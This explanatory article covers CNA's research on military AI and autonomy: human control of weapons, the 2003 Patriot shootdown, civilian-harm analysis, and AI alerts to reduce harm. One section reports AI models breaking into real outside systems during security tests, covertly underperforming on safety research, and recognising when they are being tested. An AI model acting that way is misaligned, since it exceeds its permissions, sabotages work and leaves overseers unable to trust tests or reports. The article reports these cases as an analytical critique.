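# CNA (Center for Naval Analyses) and its research on military AI and autonomy

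## CNA and its center for autonomy and AI

CNA is a nonprofit research organization in Arlington, Virginia, that advises the US Navy, the Marine Corps and other parts of the government. Its larger part is the Center for Naval Analyses, the Navy Department's only federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), meaning a privately run body that does long-term research for a government sponsor. In October 2017 CNA opened a small center on autonomy and artificial intelligence in war. Researchers there and elsewhere at CNA have written about who controls a weapon that can choose its own targets, how soldiers mistakenly attack civilians, whether AI could make such attacks rarer, and what the Chinese armed forces expect from AI.

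CNA grew out of the submarine war in the Atlantic. In March 1942, while German U-boats were sinking American ships off the East Coast, Captain Wilder Baker of the Atlantic Fleet asked Philip Morse, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assemble scientists who could work out how to find and sink the U-boats. According to CNA's history, Morse's group developed a mathematical theory of search, then looked for the data needed to turn it into usable tactics. Morse insisted on sending civilians to the military commands, which was a delicate matter at the time. The first analyst went to Miami in June 1942, and by the end of the war 43 had worked inside 15 commands. The Navy kept the group on after 1945 and in 1962 merged it with smaller advisory groups to form the Center for Naval Analyses.

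The other part of CNA, the Institute for Public Research, works for civilian agencies. It goes back to the early 1990s, when analysts who had modeled the airspace above aircraft carriers began modeling the airspace over the whole country for the Federal Aviation Administration. Its clients now include police, public health and disaster agencies at every level of government. CNA says it has more than 500 analysts, of whom 90 percent have advanced degrees and 35 percent have done analysis in the field with military units. CNA's brochure *Decision-Making Support to Government Leaders in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a total staff of nearly 700.

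### What an FFRDC may and may not do

Unlike a commercial contractor, which bids for one job after another, an FFRDC has a long-term contract with its sponsor and gives up most other business in return. According to CNA, an FFRDC may not compete for other federal requests for proposals, may do very little commercial work, and may not make or market products that the government uses. It gets steady work and unusual access to government and supplier data. The US Department of Defense (DOD), which recent official documents also call the Department of War, allows only nonprofits to run its FFRDCs, to prevent conflicts of interest.

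Part of CNA's funding comes through the Navy's research and development budget. In fiscal year 2018, the Marine Corps portion paid for six "scientific analysts" attached to senior offices such as aviation, logistics and manpower, along with support for field exercises and short-notice studies. In one short-notice job, CNA wrote a 30-page framework, at the direction of the Chief of Naval Operations, on how the Navy might link AI applications to its most important missions.

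Federal rules call for "objectivity and independence" from FFRDCs, and CNA argues that its analysts can challenge accepted practice in ways that civil servants and military subordinates would find difficult. The argument has some merit, since analysts with no product to sell have no reason to recommend buying one, and a long contract makes it easier to survive an unwelcome finding. But the same contract ties the center to one main customer, which directs much of the research, so CNA is better protected from the interests of weapons makers than from those of the Navy. CNA does choose some topics itself, and CNA (2024) announced an "innovation incubator" for projects that it funds from its own resources.

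CNA's reports carry a standard notice that they give CNA's "best opinion" at the time of issue and not necessarily the sponsor's. The notice appears, for example, in a December 2021 research memorandum that turns ethical principles for autonomous systems into questions that weapons buyers could write into their requirements and commanders could use as a checklist of risks. A CNA recommendation is therefore not DOD policy, even when DOD paid for the study, and readers need DOD's own documents to find out whether it accepted the advice.

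Much of the work never becomes public. According to the AI center's list of publications, CNA had further reports for US officials with the right credentials. The public reports are therefore a selection, probably with more general argument and less about particular weapons and incidents than the work as a whole.

### Operations analysis

CNA's standard method is operations research, also called operations analysis. CNA explains that an engineer might design a better aircraft carrier, while an operations researcher measures how crews use their current carrier and helps them use it better.

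For *Physics and physicists at the Center for Naval Analyses*, the science writer David Lindley (2013) interviewed several of CNA's physicists about how they work. He writes that the analysts first work out which parts of a messy problem they can measure, and then how to collect the data. They build a model, use it to make predictions and check those against real operations. Electronic records supply a good deal of the data and can wait until afterwards, but they are much less informative about the people involved. Harvey Spivack, who ran CNA's program on undersea warfare, said the performance of a complicated system can depend on "how and when people press the button". CNA's analysts therefore routinely spend a year or more with active units. Another analyst gave the example of a rule that sailors must report something by phone. People at headquarters can see the rule, but somebody has to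 be on the ship to see how hard it is to make the call.

After a war, CNA analysts use the same method to reconstruct what happened. CNA sent 22 field representatives to the Gulf in 1990 and 1991, and after returning they assembled an 18-volume account of what the Navy and Marine Corps had done there and what they had learned. To study accidents and mistaken attacks, analysts reconstruct each incident from its records, then compare many incidents to look for recurring causes.

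CNA's work on AI is unusual because it starts from what went wrong in real operations, most of which involved no AI. This method misses incidents that nobody recorded. Also, few forces have used weapons that select their own targets, so conclusions about such weapons rest on an analogy with the mistakes people make with ordinary weapons.

### The center since 2017

CNA announced its Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence on October 20, 2017. The Pentagon was then pursuing its "Third Offset", a plan to keep the American military lead through new technology, especially AI and autonomy. As reasons for the center, its founding statement cited rival powers' aggressive pursuit of autonomy, commercial research spending that far exceeded the military's, and the risk that the technology would behave unpredictably and, in some settings, kill civilians. Drawing on its own work, CNA added that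 many of the likely mistakes had happened before in other forms, and that the military could avoid them by studying past operations.

The center listed seven people but could call on more than 250 researchers across CNA. Larry Lewis was its director and Andrew Ilachinski its principal research scientist. Diane Vavrichek, a research scientist, had just published a book with Lewis on drone strikes and civilian casualties. David Broyles led the research team, which also included Anna Williams, Kevin Pollpeter, who studies the Chinese military, and Samuel Bendett, who studies the Russian military.

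Lewis, who has a doctorate in chemistry from Rice University, came to AI from the study of civilian casualties. According to an older CNA biography, *Larry Lewis*, he spent a decade analyzing real operations and was the main author of many of DOD's Joint Lessons Learned studies, including one on civilian casualties in support of General David Petraeus and other senior commanders. He then advised the State Department on civilian harm. In that job, according to a newer CNA biography, *Larry Lewis, Ph.D*, he wrote the 2016 executive order on civilian casualties and joined the US delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. He had therefore helped make American policy on the subject before he began to study it at CNA. This gave him access and inside knowledge, but it also means he is not an outside critic.

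The center's public work was broad for such a small group. CNA listed surveys of AI, robots and swarms, a primer for Marine Corps leaders, an assessment of arms control, and a study for US Fleet Forces Command of whether unmanned vessels and aircraft change the risk of escalation at sea. It also listed the reports on human control and the risks of AI for which the center became best known.

It also had a weekly podcast, "AI with AI", a pun on Ilachinski's initials. He and Broyles discussed the week's research and news and what it might mean for armed forces. CNA's *AI with AI* says the views were the speakers' own and not necessarily those of CNA or its sponsors. In one early episode, CNA's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Lewis and Broyles discussed common fears about military AI, from the end of the world to the lack of anyone to hold accountable, and then more practical risks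 in training, testing and operations. In the last episode, CNA's *All Good Things*, from February 2023, the hosts recalled starting six years earlier with the news that AlphaGo had beaten the world champion at Go, so the 2025 brochure must be wrong to date the podcast's launch to 2019. They finished the episode by discussing an amateur who had since found a way to beat a top Go program by 14 games to one.

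CNA appears to have renamed and widened the center rather than closed it. The old web pages are now in an archive, and CNA calls Lewis the center's founder instead of its director. By October 2025 it was called the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, though the exact date of the change is unclear. The original mission was to bring autonomy and AI into military operations effectively, but in 2026 CNA's *Center for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* offered help to government agencies in general, including the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services.

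The 2025 brochure names Broyles and Erin Mohres as contacts. Its projects include a method for the Space Force to rank possible uses of AI, software that analyzes drone and satellite video for DOD, language models for FEMA, and a framework for the FAA to judge whether AI products are safe enough. It lists no project on civilian casualties or human control of weapons. CNA's *Incubator Projects* covers work not done for clients, including an in-house language model named Morse Code and a study of AI agents.

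The older line of research continues under Lewis. According to his current biography, he leads DOD projects on AI safety and the responsible use of autonomous systems. Lawfare's *Larry Lewis* describes him as the leader of CNA's program on civilian harm mitigation, which means reducing harm to civilians more than the law requires.

### Autonomy, the law of war and American policy

An automated system follows steps its designers fixed in advance, like a land mine that explodes under pressure. An autonomous system chooses its own steps toward a goal, within limits, in conditions its designers did not individually specify. The line between the two is blurry. One of the center's papers listed four main gaps that DOD faced, including the lack of an agreed framework for autonomy and a tendency to underestimate how unpredictable autonomous systems are.

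Debates about autonomous weapons usually focus on the human's role in an attack. With a human "in the loop", a person selects the target or group of targets and the weapon only carries out the attack. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon can do this without anyone having to select targets or watch. All three phrases describe the last moments of an attack and leave out the planning and intelligence that came before. The center's main dispute with other participants in the international talks came to be over whether "human control" should cover those earlier stages as well.

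The law of war applies to attacks with any weapon. The duty of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objects. The duty to take precautions requires them to do what is feasible to verify a target, to choose means and methods that limit harm to civilians, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be wrong. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. An attack can satisfy all of these rules and still kill civilians, because a commander may make a reasonable mistake. CNA's research on civilian harm is largely about such mistakes.

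The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and a revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that the 2012 version defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human involvement. Its list of possible causes of failure began with human error and breakdowns between human and machine, and also included malfunctions, lost communications, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks.

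The directive's central rule is that designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording leaves the appropriate level open and does not require a person to approve every shot. An official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system. Senior officials must review most weapons that would select and attack targets on their own, once before formal development and again before fielding, though some defensive systems under human supervision are exempt. Testing must show that a weapon functions as expected. A letter from Senator Ruben Gallego to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Gallego, 2026) adds that the weapon must stay within geographic limits and allow people to terminate its use. Users must take appropriate care and obey the law of war, the rules of engagement and the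 weapon's safety rules, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). It is hard to judge from outside how strict the review is in practice, as DOD has disclosed very little about how it has applied the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

DOD is also under orders to replace the 2023 text. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which told DOD to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Gallego asked what would protect American troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or narrowed the room for human judgment. Others argued about definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the software linking sensors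 to strikes is itself a weapon system and that the definition should say so. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written in July while the update was pending, calls only for tighter wording, because people routinely confuse the existing categories. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been preparing to use more of these weapons. In early October, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the deadlines for setting it up.

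The main international forum has been the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts or bans weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its member states have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a few objectors can hold up a new agreement. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums still have no agreed definition of these weapons. In *CNA Statement to UN Group of Government Experts*, Lewis (2018) said he had joined the talks in 2016, "first as a diplomat and now as a scientist". He thought the delegations had not defined the problem well enough and were "still talking past one another".

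## Human control of weapons and AI safety for the Navy

Many participants in the UN talks thought the safeguard against autonomous weapons was a rule that a person must make the final decision to fire. In *Redefining Human Control*, which CNA (2018) published in March, Lewis argued that this rule would protect civilians less than its supporters hoped, because soldiers sometimes get that decision badly wrong. He wanted people to control the whole targeting process, from planning and intelligence to the decision to fire and the review afterwards. He also wanted the talks to judge weapons by how often they cause inadvertent engagements, meaning attacks that hit civilians or friendly forces by mistake.

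The idea came from CNA's earlier advice on making autonomous weapons usable. CNA's *Insights for the Third Offset*, the summary of an 84-page report from September 2017, urged DOD to follow commercial AI closely, make autonomous systems work with one another and help lethal ones avoid inadvertent engagements. It also recommended promoting "freedom of action" for such systems, partly by talking to Congress, international bodies and civil society groups. CNA warned that the controversy over lethal autonomy could affect whether the United States was able and willing to use these weapons. Because CNA aimed from the start both to protect civilians and to keep the weapons available, the evidence deserves a close look.

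### Mistakes at the moment of firing

Most of that evidence comes from Afghanistan and Iraq. According to CNA, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties US forces were responsible for in Afghanistan. In these cases, troops aimed at civilians they mistook for fighters, rather than hitting bystanders by missing a valid target. In Kunar Province in 2011, soldiers whose post had been attacked every day for a week saw people moving rocks on a nearby ridge, one with what looked like a weapon on their back. The commander approved an attack. The people were girls aged 6 to 17 cutting grass with sickles, and the attack killed one and wounded four.

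In Uruzgan in 2010, the mistake began earlier. Analysts watching video from a Predator drone reported children in a convoy, but they could communicate with the ground troops only through the drone's crew, and the troops never learned of the children. Helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped when they saw people in brightly colored clothes, which in Afghanistan usually meant women. The case supports Lewis's point about the earlier stages, but it also shows that the people firing the weapons can cut an attack short.

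Lewis's figure for fratricide (mistaken attacks on one's own side) comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where such attacks caused 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17 percent. Those 19 casualties came from few incidents. At Nasiriyah, aircraft called in to help one Marine company attacked another, and American fire killed at least ten Marines, so this attack may account for more than half of the 19.

Lewis's most surprising figure comes from an earlier study of his, which found that drones in Afghanistan had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents of manned aircraft, despite their good cameras and small, precise weapons. Lewis blamed a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing, and thought that the drones' reputation for precision had made forces careless about procedure. A footnote limits the finding to that period and operational context. The report also omits the number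 of strikes behind the ratio, so readers cannot tell how similar the work of drones and manned aircraft was. The finding is still a useful warning against judging a weapon by its technical features alone.

Lewis's positive evidence comes from Afghanistan, where commanders gradually reduced civilian casualties from 2009, partly by making decisions earlier, when troops were under less pressure. Mistakes like those in Uruzgan and Kunar still happened. US military doctrine already treats planning, direction, setting priorities and keeping friendly forces out of each other's way as functions of control, and Lewis wanted the UN talks to do the same.

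### The Patriot shootdown

Lewis's main worked example is an accident with an automated weapon. On April 2, 2003, two Navy F/A-18 jets were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad when a Patriot battery, part of the Army's air defense missile system, misclassified the lead aircraft as a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending. The battery shot the jet down and killed the pilot. A debate confined to the last step would ask only who or what launched the missile. CNA identified several earlier points at which people could have prevented it:

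- Planners placed Patriot batteries in the Karbala Gap, and the jets flew into their coverage on the way home.
- Planners set up no return corridors, which would have told the batteries where to expect friendly aircraft.
- The crew of an E-3 radar plane had reported the jets as friendly, but was not working with other units toward one shared picture of the sky.
- The Patriot crew was tracking the jets as "unknown" and did not match them with the E-3's report. Its training and doctrine had not emphasized this task.
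- Nobody passed the engagement decision to higher command, which might have known more.
- The operator ordered the firing units into operate mode without first examining the track.

CNA's reports give different accounts of the operator's last action before the system fired. In the main account from March 2018, the system fired automatically a few seconds after the order to switch to operate mode, but a later page of the same report says the system waited for approval. *AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, August 2018) says the operator approved the system's recommendation to fire, and *AI Safety* (Lewis, 2019) repeats this.

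The account in which the launcher fired automatically is probably right. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, drew on more than 35 years of work on Army air defense as an engineering psychologist. He writes that after Patriot shot down a British Tornado earlier in the war, crews kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. The tactical director then ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

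The difference matters for Lewis's argument because if the operator approved a bad recommendation, a person with the final say trusted a machine too much. But in Hawley's account, nobody knowingly decided to fire, so the shootdown is weak evidence that a human decision at that point adds little protection. It is better evidence that crews need to know which order will make a weapon fire. Hawley's early studies had found the automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because its software handled ambiguous situations poorly, and the Army told crews in its first guidance not to use the mode. By his count, 2 of Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements in the 2003 war hit friendly aircraft.

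### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

Lewis had error rates for humans but not for autonomous weapons, so he could not show that machines err less. He adopted a standard from the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller that a machine should pose no greater risk to civilians than a human soldier would. Armed forces could test this by recording and comparing the performance of both. The March report added that if autonomous weapons turned out to be safer, the law of war might even oblige states to use them, since it requires feasible precautions to spare civilians.

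However, the data arrive only after the weapons have been used, and the drone study shows how wrong expectations can be before then. Lewis proposed using the weapons first where civilians are rare or easy to distinguish, such as under water and in air defense, and moving to harder settings after learning from the easier ones. This is sensible, but CNA acknowledges that fratricide remains a risk in air defense, where the Patriot shootdown happened.

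Lewis also compared autonomous weapons to self-driving cars. A University of Michigan study from October 2015 found that self-driving cars were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, although they were never at fault. They followed the rules of the road but could not anticipate other people's bad driving. Similarly, he argued, a weapon that complies with the law of war may still kill civilians whom a more careful design would have spared, so complying with the law is necessary but not enough.

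The number is now badly out of date, since it described early test vehicles that had driven little more than a million miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since published comparisons covering more than 50 million miles in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The general point about rules and outcomes still holds, and the newer record gives some support to the hope that machines can outperform people. But an enemy has every reason to deceive a weapon, a problem that driverless cars seldom face from other drivers.

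### Other reasons for human control

A better safety record alone would not answer the objections of some supporters of human control, who care about more than accuracy. Article 36, a British disarmament group, argued in a 2016 background paper that adequate control requires a person to fire the weapon or activate it for the particular engagement, and that systems operating without this are unacceptable.

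The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is closer to Lewis. It looks for human control at three stages: when developers design and test the weapon, when someone activates it, and when it selects and attacks targets. In 2017 it also called for limits on the weapon's tasks, targets, surroundings, running time and movement. But Neil Davison of the ICRC told CNA that a person would probably still need to fire the weapon or be able to call off the attack. In 2020 the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) jointly recommended combining limits on the weapon and where it operates with continuing human supervision. Both organizations therefore accept control over the wider process as a supplement to control over the attack.

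CNA is less consistent on this point. In the report, it proposes that the talks focus on outcomes "instead" of human control, but also says that control should cover "not just" the final decision. The second is easier to defend, because nothing in the evidence from Afghanistan suggests that better planning makes a final human check useless.

Another purpose of human control is to keep someone responsible for what a weapon does. A court can try a soldier who commits a war crime, but critics fear that nobody would answer for the same act by a machine. Lewis replied that narrow AI, meaning software built for one specific task, creates no such gap. Investigators would treat it like any other weapon, and the person who decided to use it would be responsible for any fault they could have anticipated. This works for predictable faults, but the same report warns that AI systems can be "black boxes"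 that cannot be fully predicted and may change after testing. It is then much harder to show that a commander should have foreseen the failure.

Human Rights Watch also appealed to public conscience, which a clause in the law of war mentions. It cited a 2013 survey in which 68 percent of Americans with a view opposed fully autonomous weapons, as did 73 percent of active-duty military personnel. Lewis objected that opinion about new technology changes quickly and that polls are a poor source of law. He preferred an open debate with reasons and evidence. He did accept outright that policy should keep AI out of "signature strikes", in which forces attack people based on their behavior without knowing who they are.

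The UN talks have not produced a treaty specifying which decisions human control must cover. A CCW review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, after an all-night session, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. More than 100 states had wanted new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian. Because the 128 parties decide by consensus, Russia's objections were enough to stop them. The parties agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Channel NewsAsia's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker text to American as well as Russian opposition. Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028.

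### The 2019 safety plan

In September 2019, while the diplomats argued, Lewis wrote a safety plan for the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations on what the Navy could do by itself. He thought DOD was treating safety as the "forgotten stepchild of ethics" because it was drafting ethical principles and looking for ethicists but had taken no comparable steps to prevent accidents, which needs technical and operational experts.

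The plan starts with three general risks of AI. Biased data can produce unfair decisions, for example about whom to promote or detain. Even the engineers who build a system may be unable to predict or explain its output. An enemy can also take control of a system, or tamper with it less visibly by corrupting its training data or making tiny changes to an image that cause the software to misread it. Lewis thought the Navy lacked the expertise to research these problems alone. In 2018 the five biggest technology companies spent 15 times as much on research as the US government spent on information technology research, so he advised the Navy to work with industry and universities.

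Decision aids, which filter information or recommend an action and leave the choice to a person, bring further risks. They can overload their users, hide the assumptions behind a recommendation or learn bad habits from the people they observe. The main danger is that people will trust them too much or too little. In an experiment at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, 40 people watched a guide robot go the wrong way, turn in circles or shut down, and all of them still followed it in what seemed to be an emergency. Troops in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes made the opposite mistake and kept using familiar equipment when they had something better. Lewis called the right amount "Goldilocks" trust, based on experience of what a system can and cannot do. He wanted to build it through repeated experiments with people and machines working together, and detailed measurements of the results.

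He applied the causes of past accidents to autonomous systems. In most fratricide cases, someone on the friendly side knew who the target was, but that information never reached the shooter. Civilians die when forces do not know they are there, mistake them for fighters, fail to recognize a protected site or attack too soon. An autonomous vessel could also start a wider conflict by crossing a border or colliding with another ship.

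Lewis proposed nine ways to reduce these risks. He explained two of them, the concept of operations and the system's characteristics, using the defense of a naval port as an example. He also suggested experiments to find the best mix of all nine. The other rows of the table extend his port example.

| Measure | What it could mean for autonomous boats guarding a port |
| --- | --- |
| Shape the environment | Mark a closed zone so that intruders stand out and there is more time to react |
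| Shape the concept of operations | Position sensors and weapons to leave time for warnings before any use of force |
| Change the system's characteristics | Fit equipment that can warn a ship or disable it without killing |
| Maintain awareness of the situation | Track and identify harbor traffic long before a decision is due |
| Choose the mode of autonomy | Require human approval in ordinary traffic and allow faster modes only under serious attack |
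| Supervise and intervene | Have an operator compare the boats' positions with those of friendly and civilian vessels |
| Limit the weapon's effects | Use smaller weapons, and only in certain waters or against certain types of target |
| Accept risk to the machine | Send a boat closer to check a suspicious vessel, since it has no crew to lose |
| Plan for lost contact | Program the boats to return to a set point if jamming cuts the link |

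People would carry out most of these measures before any attack began, so the table gives practical examples of Lewis's broad idea of human control. The eighth measure is also an advantage of unmanned systems, because frightened soldiers sometimes kill civilians in mistaken self-defense. The plan includes no estimate of how much each measure would help. It also allows commanders to tolerate a higher risk of mistakes when the threat is greater.

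### What the plan did not foresee

Lewis assumed that the Navy would use only narrow AI. He wrote that general AI, able to adapt to new problems across many fields, was decades away if it was possible at all, and that a narrow system could not cope with even a slight change to its task. This assumption is now outdated. By 2026 a single model could write software, prove theorems and operate a computer for hours, and people routinely gave such models tasks nobody had specifically trained them to do.

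The plan's list of risks therefore covers bad data, unpredictable output, enemy interference and misplaced trust, but omits a capable system that pursues its task by means its users would forbid. Anthropic (September 2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, described models that broke into real outside systems during security tests and discounted signs that the systems were real. The list also omits a system that quietly does poor work, which OpenAI (November 2026) reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute (October 2026) found that newer models more often said they were being tested. This undermines the experiments on which Lewis relied, because good behavior in a trial may be a poor guide to behavior in service.

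None of these cases involved a weapon, and several of the nine measures, such as limits on where a system may operate, would help whatever caused the failure. The cases are a bigger problem for Lewis's answer on responsibility, because he explicitly limited it to narrow AI.

### From recommendations to Navy practice

*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) presents CNA's checklist for weapons buyers and commanders. The team collected 4,641 items from almost 200 documents, including some by campaigners for a ban. They removed duplicates and items that were unrelated to autonomy or impossible to measure or act on, which left 565 questions in 13 groups. The groups include legal accountability, command and control, audit logs, testing, and the length and area of a mission. The team did not rank the questions, because their importance depends on the mission and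 can't be reliably judged by how often documents mention them. For example, only two documents raised the need to recognize an act of surrender. The team wanted DOD to include features that enable ethical use in its contracts as mandatory, testable requirements.

The checklist is more thorough than the nine measures but harder to use. Its filter tends to leave out the objection that a machine should never decide to kill a person, because that objection is difficult to express as a test. There was also little to apply the checklist to at first. Stumborg and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2021, nobody had yet put forward a weapon that needed the senior review under DOD's directive on autonomous weapons.

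CNA worked on Navy policy more directly in 2019, when it joined the team writing an AI framework for the Navy and Marine Corps. The team had an outline but was making little progress on the text, so CNA offered to write the first draft. Some members saw no need for a section on policy, and CNA used its own research to argue for one. The draft in *An AI Framework for the Department of the Navy* (Lewis and Vavrichek, 2019) calls for training that builds appropriate trust, new tests for systems that adapt, and a policy on AI in decisions to use force. It lists friendly fire, civilian casualties and accidental escalation as risks the Navy must reduce. CNA labels the work a quick-response analysis whose data, analysis and findings may change. The draft shows how CNA's ideas reached the people writing Navy policy, but CNA wrote it, so it is not evidence that the Navy accepted those ideas.

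DOD has also been slow to staff this work. In 2019, Lewis asked for a designated person or office responsible for AI safety in the Navy. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that DOD's office for responsible AI was understaffed.

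## Civilian harm, AI tools to reduce it, and Pentagon policy

CNA's research on civilian harm grew out of its work on friendly fire. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its analysts reconstructed friendly-fire attacks from investigation reports, digital records from weapons and data links, and press coverage. In one case, a pilot had linked correct information about an enemy to the wrong place on the ground, and the attack hit civilians as well as friendly troops. This suggested that the method could explain civilian casualties too. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) describe what the method revealed in Iraq and Afghanistan and ask whether AI could prevent some of the same mistakes.

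### Counting harm in Iraq and Afghanistan

In Iraq, most civilian casualties came from "escalation of force" incidents, in which soldiers at checkpoints or in convoys fired at people who seemed threatening. The US-led force began tracking these incidents in 2004 and counted more than 500 casualties in the first half of 2005. It then changed its tactics, and the number fell sharply. CNA analyzed the data only after the drop, so its analysis did not cause the improvement.

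In Afghanistan, the international force began tracking civilian casualties in late 2008 as a public relations effort to answer outside allegations. Staff kept a spreadsheet with the date, place, unit, type of operation and number of casualties. In 2009, CNA led a team that compared the incidents with operational records and outside reports. The team found that earlier measures had failed because commanders had assumed that civilians died as bystanders near valid targets and had overlooked how often troops misidentified civilians.

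CNA also calculated a harm rate, the share of strikes that harmed civilians. Suppose a force carries out 200 strikes in May, 10 of which harm civilians, and 100 strikes in June, 8 of which do. Fewer strikes harm civilians in June, but the harm rate rises from 5 to 8 percent, so the average strike is more likely to harm civilians.

A strike that wounds one person affects the rate as much as one that kills thirty. The rate also depends on someone discovering the harm. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini et al., 2022) cites a Joint Staff review in which outside reports accounted for 58 percent of the civilian casualties DOD identified from 2015 to 2017. If a force stopped considering outside reports, its measured rate would therefore fall even if it harmed just as many civilians.

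The 2009 findings led to a revised directive on air strikes and new guidance for checkpoints, and CNA kept looking for gaps. Crews became more careful about bombing compounds, as the directive required, but several strikes still hit gatherings of people in the open. Some strikes that began in self-defense continued after the danger had passed. Others hit a target a second time and harmed people who had come to help, because nobody had properly reassessed the risk. Commanders issued new guidance on each problem. CNA also found that although warning shots had harmed a few civilians, banning them increased casualties overall because soldiers lost one of their few ways to alert a driver.

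According to CNA, civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year of the first changes and then kept falling. CNA gives no yearly counts, but United Nations monitors saw a similar trend. They attributed 596 civilian deaths in 2009 to Afghan and international forces, 28 percent fewer than in 2008. The United States was sending more troops, which would otherwise probably have raised the number. However, a new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, made protecting civilians a priority in the same months, and no comparable force was still following the old orders. The new orders probably helped, but it is impossible to say how much of the fall they caused, let alone how much came from CNA's advice.

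A later episode links CNA's analysis more directly to a fall in civilian harm. In January 2011, CNA noticed that harm rates were rising for several types of operation and told headquarters why. Headquarters changed its procedures, and the rates went back down, though they might have fallen anyway, as rates often do after a brief jump.

### Causes of harm and possible uses of AI

By 2022, CNA had studied about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, including some in Syria, Somalia and Yemen. Lewis and Ilachinski divide the causes into misidentification (the first two rows below) and collateral damage (the rest).

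| Cause | How it happens |
| --- | --- |
| Misperception | Troops see a threat in a civilian's appearance or behavior |
| Misassociation | Troops link correct information about an enemy to the wrong person, vehicle or place |
| Expected harm | Commanders foresee harm to bystanders and judge it proportionate |
| Unnoticed presence | Planners miss civilians in a building or vehicle, or civilians arrive after the planners' estimate |
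| Transient presence | Civilians enter the target area around the time of the attack |
| Unexpected effects | The weapon misses, damages a neighboring building or sets off another explosion |

In *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, a 2023 summary, CNA identifies 12 pathways to civilian harm in more than 2,000 incidents. At least one pathway was present in every incident, and most of the harm was unexpected. CNA says AI could at least partly address all 12 pathways, but it reports no tests of this.

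Lewis and Ilachinski then list the points at which a military can act to protect civilians, which they call the civilian protection life cycle. It starts with the mission and its rules, then covers planning and the operation. Afterwards the force assesses the harm, responds to the victims and learns from the incident. It applies some lessons to the current operation and others to training, doctrine and equipment for later wars.

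To look for uses of AI, they made a table pairing 26 actions from this cycle with 33 types of AI application, and marked about 190 of the 858 pairs as ones where the application might help. Working out how civilians normally live and move in an area had the most matches, with 19. "Tactical patience", meaning taking extra time to check before attacking, had 18.

The table is best read as a brainstorming exercise. The authors chose the marks themselves and acknowledge that readers may dispute some of them. The totals are also inconsistent, with 43 matches for carrying out operations in one place and 35 in another. A second, more useful table links four leading causes of harm to nine countermeasures and the AI methods that might support them. The authors considered some tasks too open-ended for AI, such as thinking of alternatives to an attack. Lewis's 2019 safety plan reflects the same outdated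 view of the technology.

### The four alerts

The authors recommend starting with four alerts. For the first, software would watch the drone's video and warn the crew when new people or vehicles entered the target area. Drone operators often zoom in just before firing, so they can't see who is approaching from the side. The software could still miss anyone under a roof or outside the camera's view, and a warning might come too late to stop or redirect the weapon. Crews would learn to ignore the alert if false alarms were frequent.

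Another alert would warn of changes since planners estimated the likely harm to civilians. An attack may come days or weeks after that estimate, and militaries have no standard way to check whether it still holds. The software would compare the planners' images with recent ones and point out differences, such as extra cars beside a building. But changes in shadows and camera angles could also show up as differences. A family that was already indoors when the planners took their images would produce no difference, so the lack of an alert could make a bad estimate look more reliable.

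The alert for a swapped vehicle addresses misassociation, which happens, for example, when a drone crew correctly follows an enemy's car, loses it in traffic and then follows a civilian's car by mistake. Software would compare the vehicle with earlier video of the target and warn the crew if it was probably a different one. The comparison would be hardest with common car models and after a gap in the video. The alert can't help if the first identification was wrong, because the crew would have been following the same civilian's car all along.

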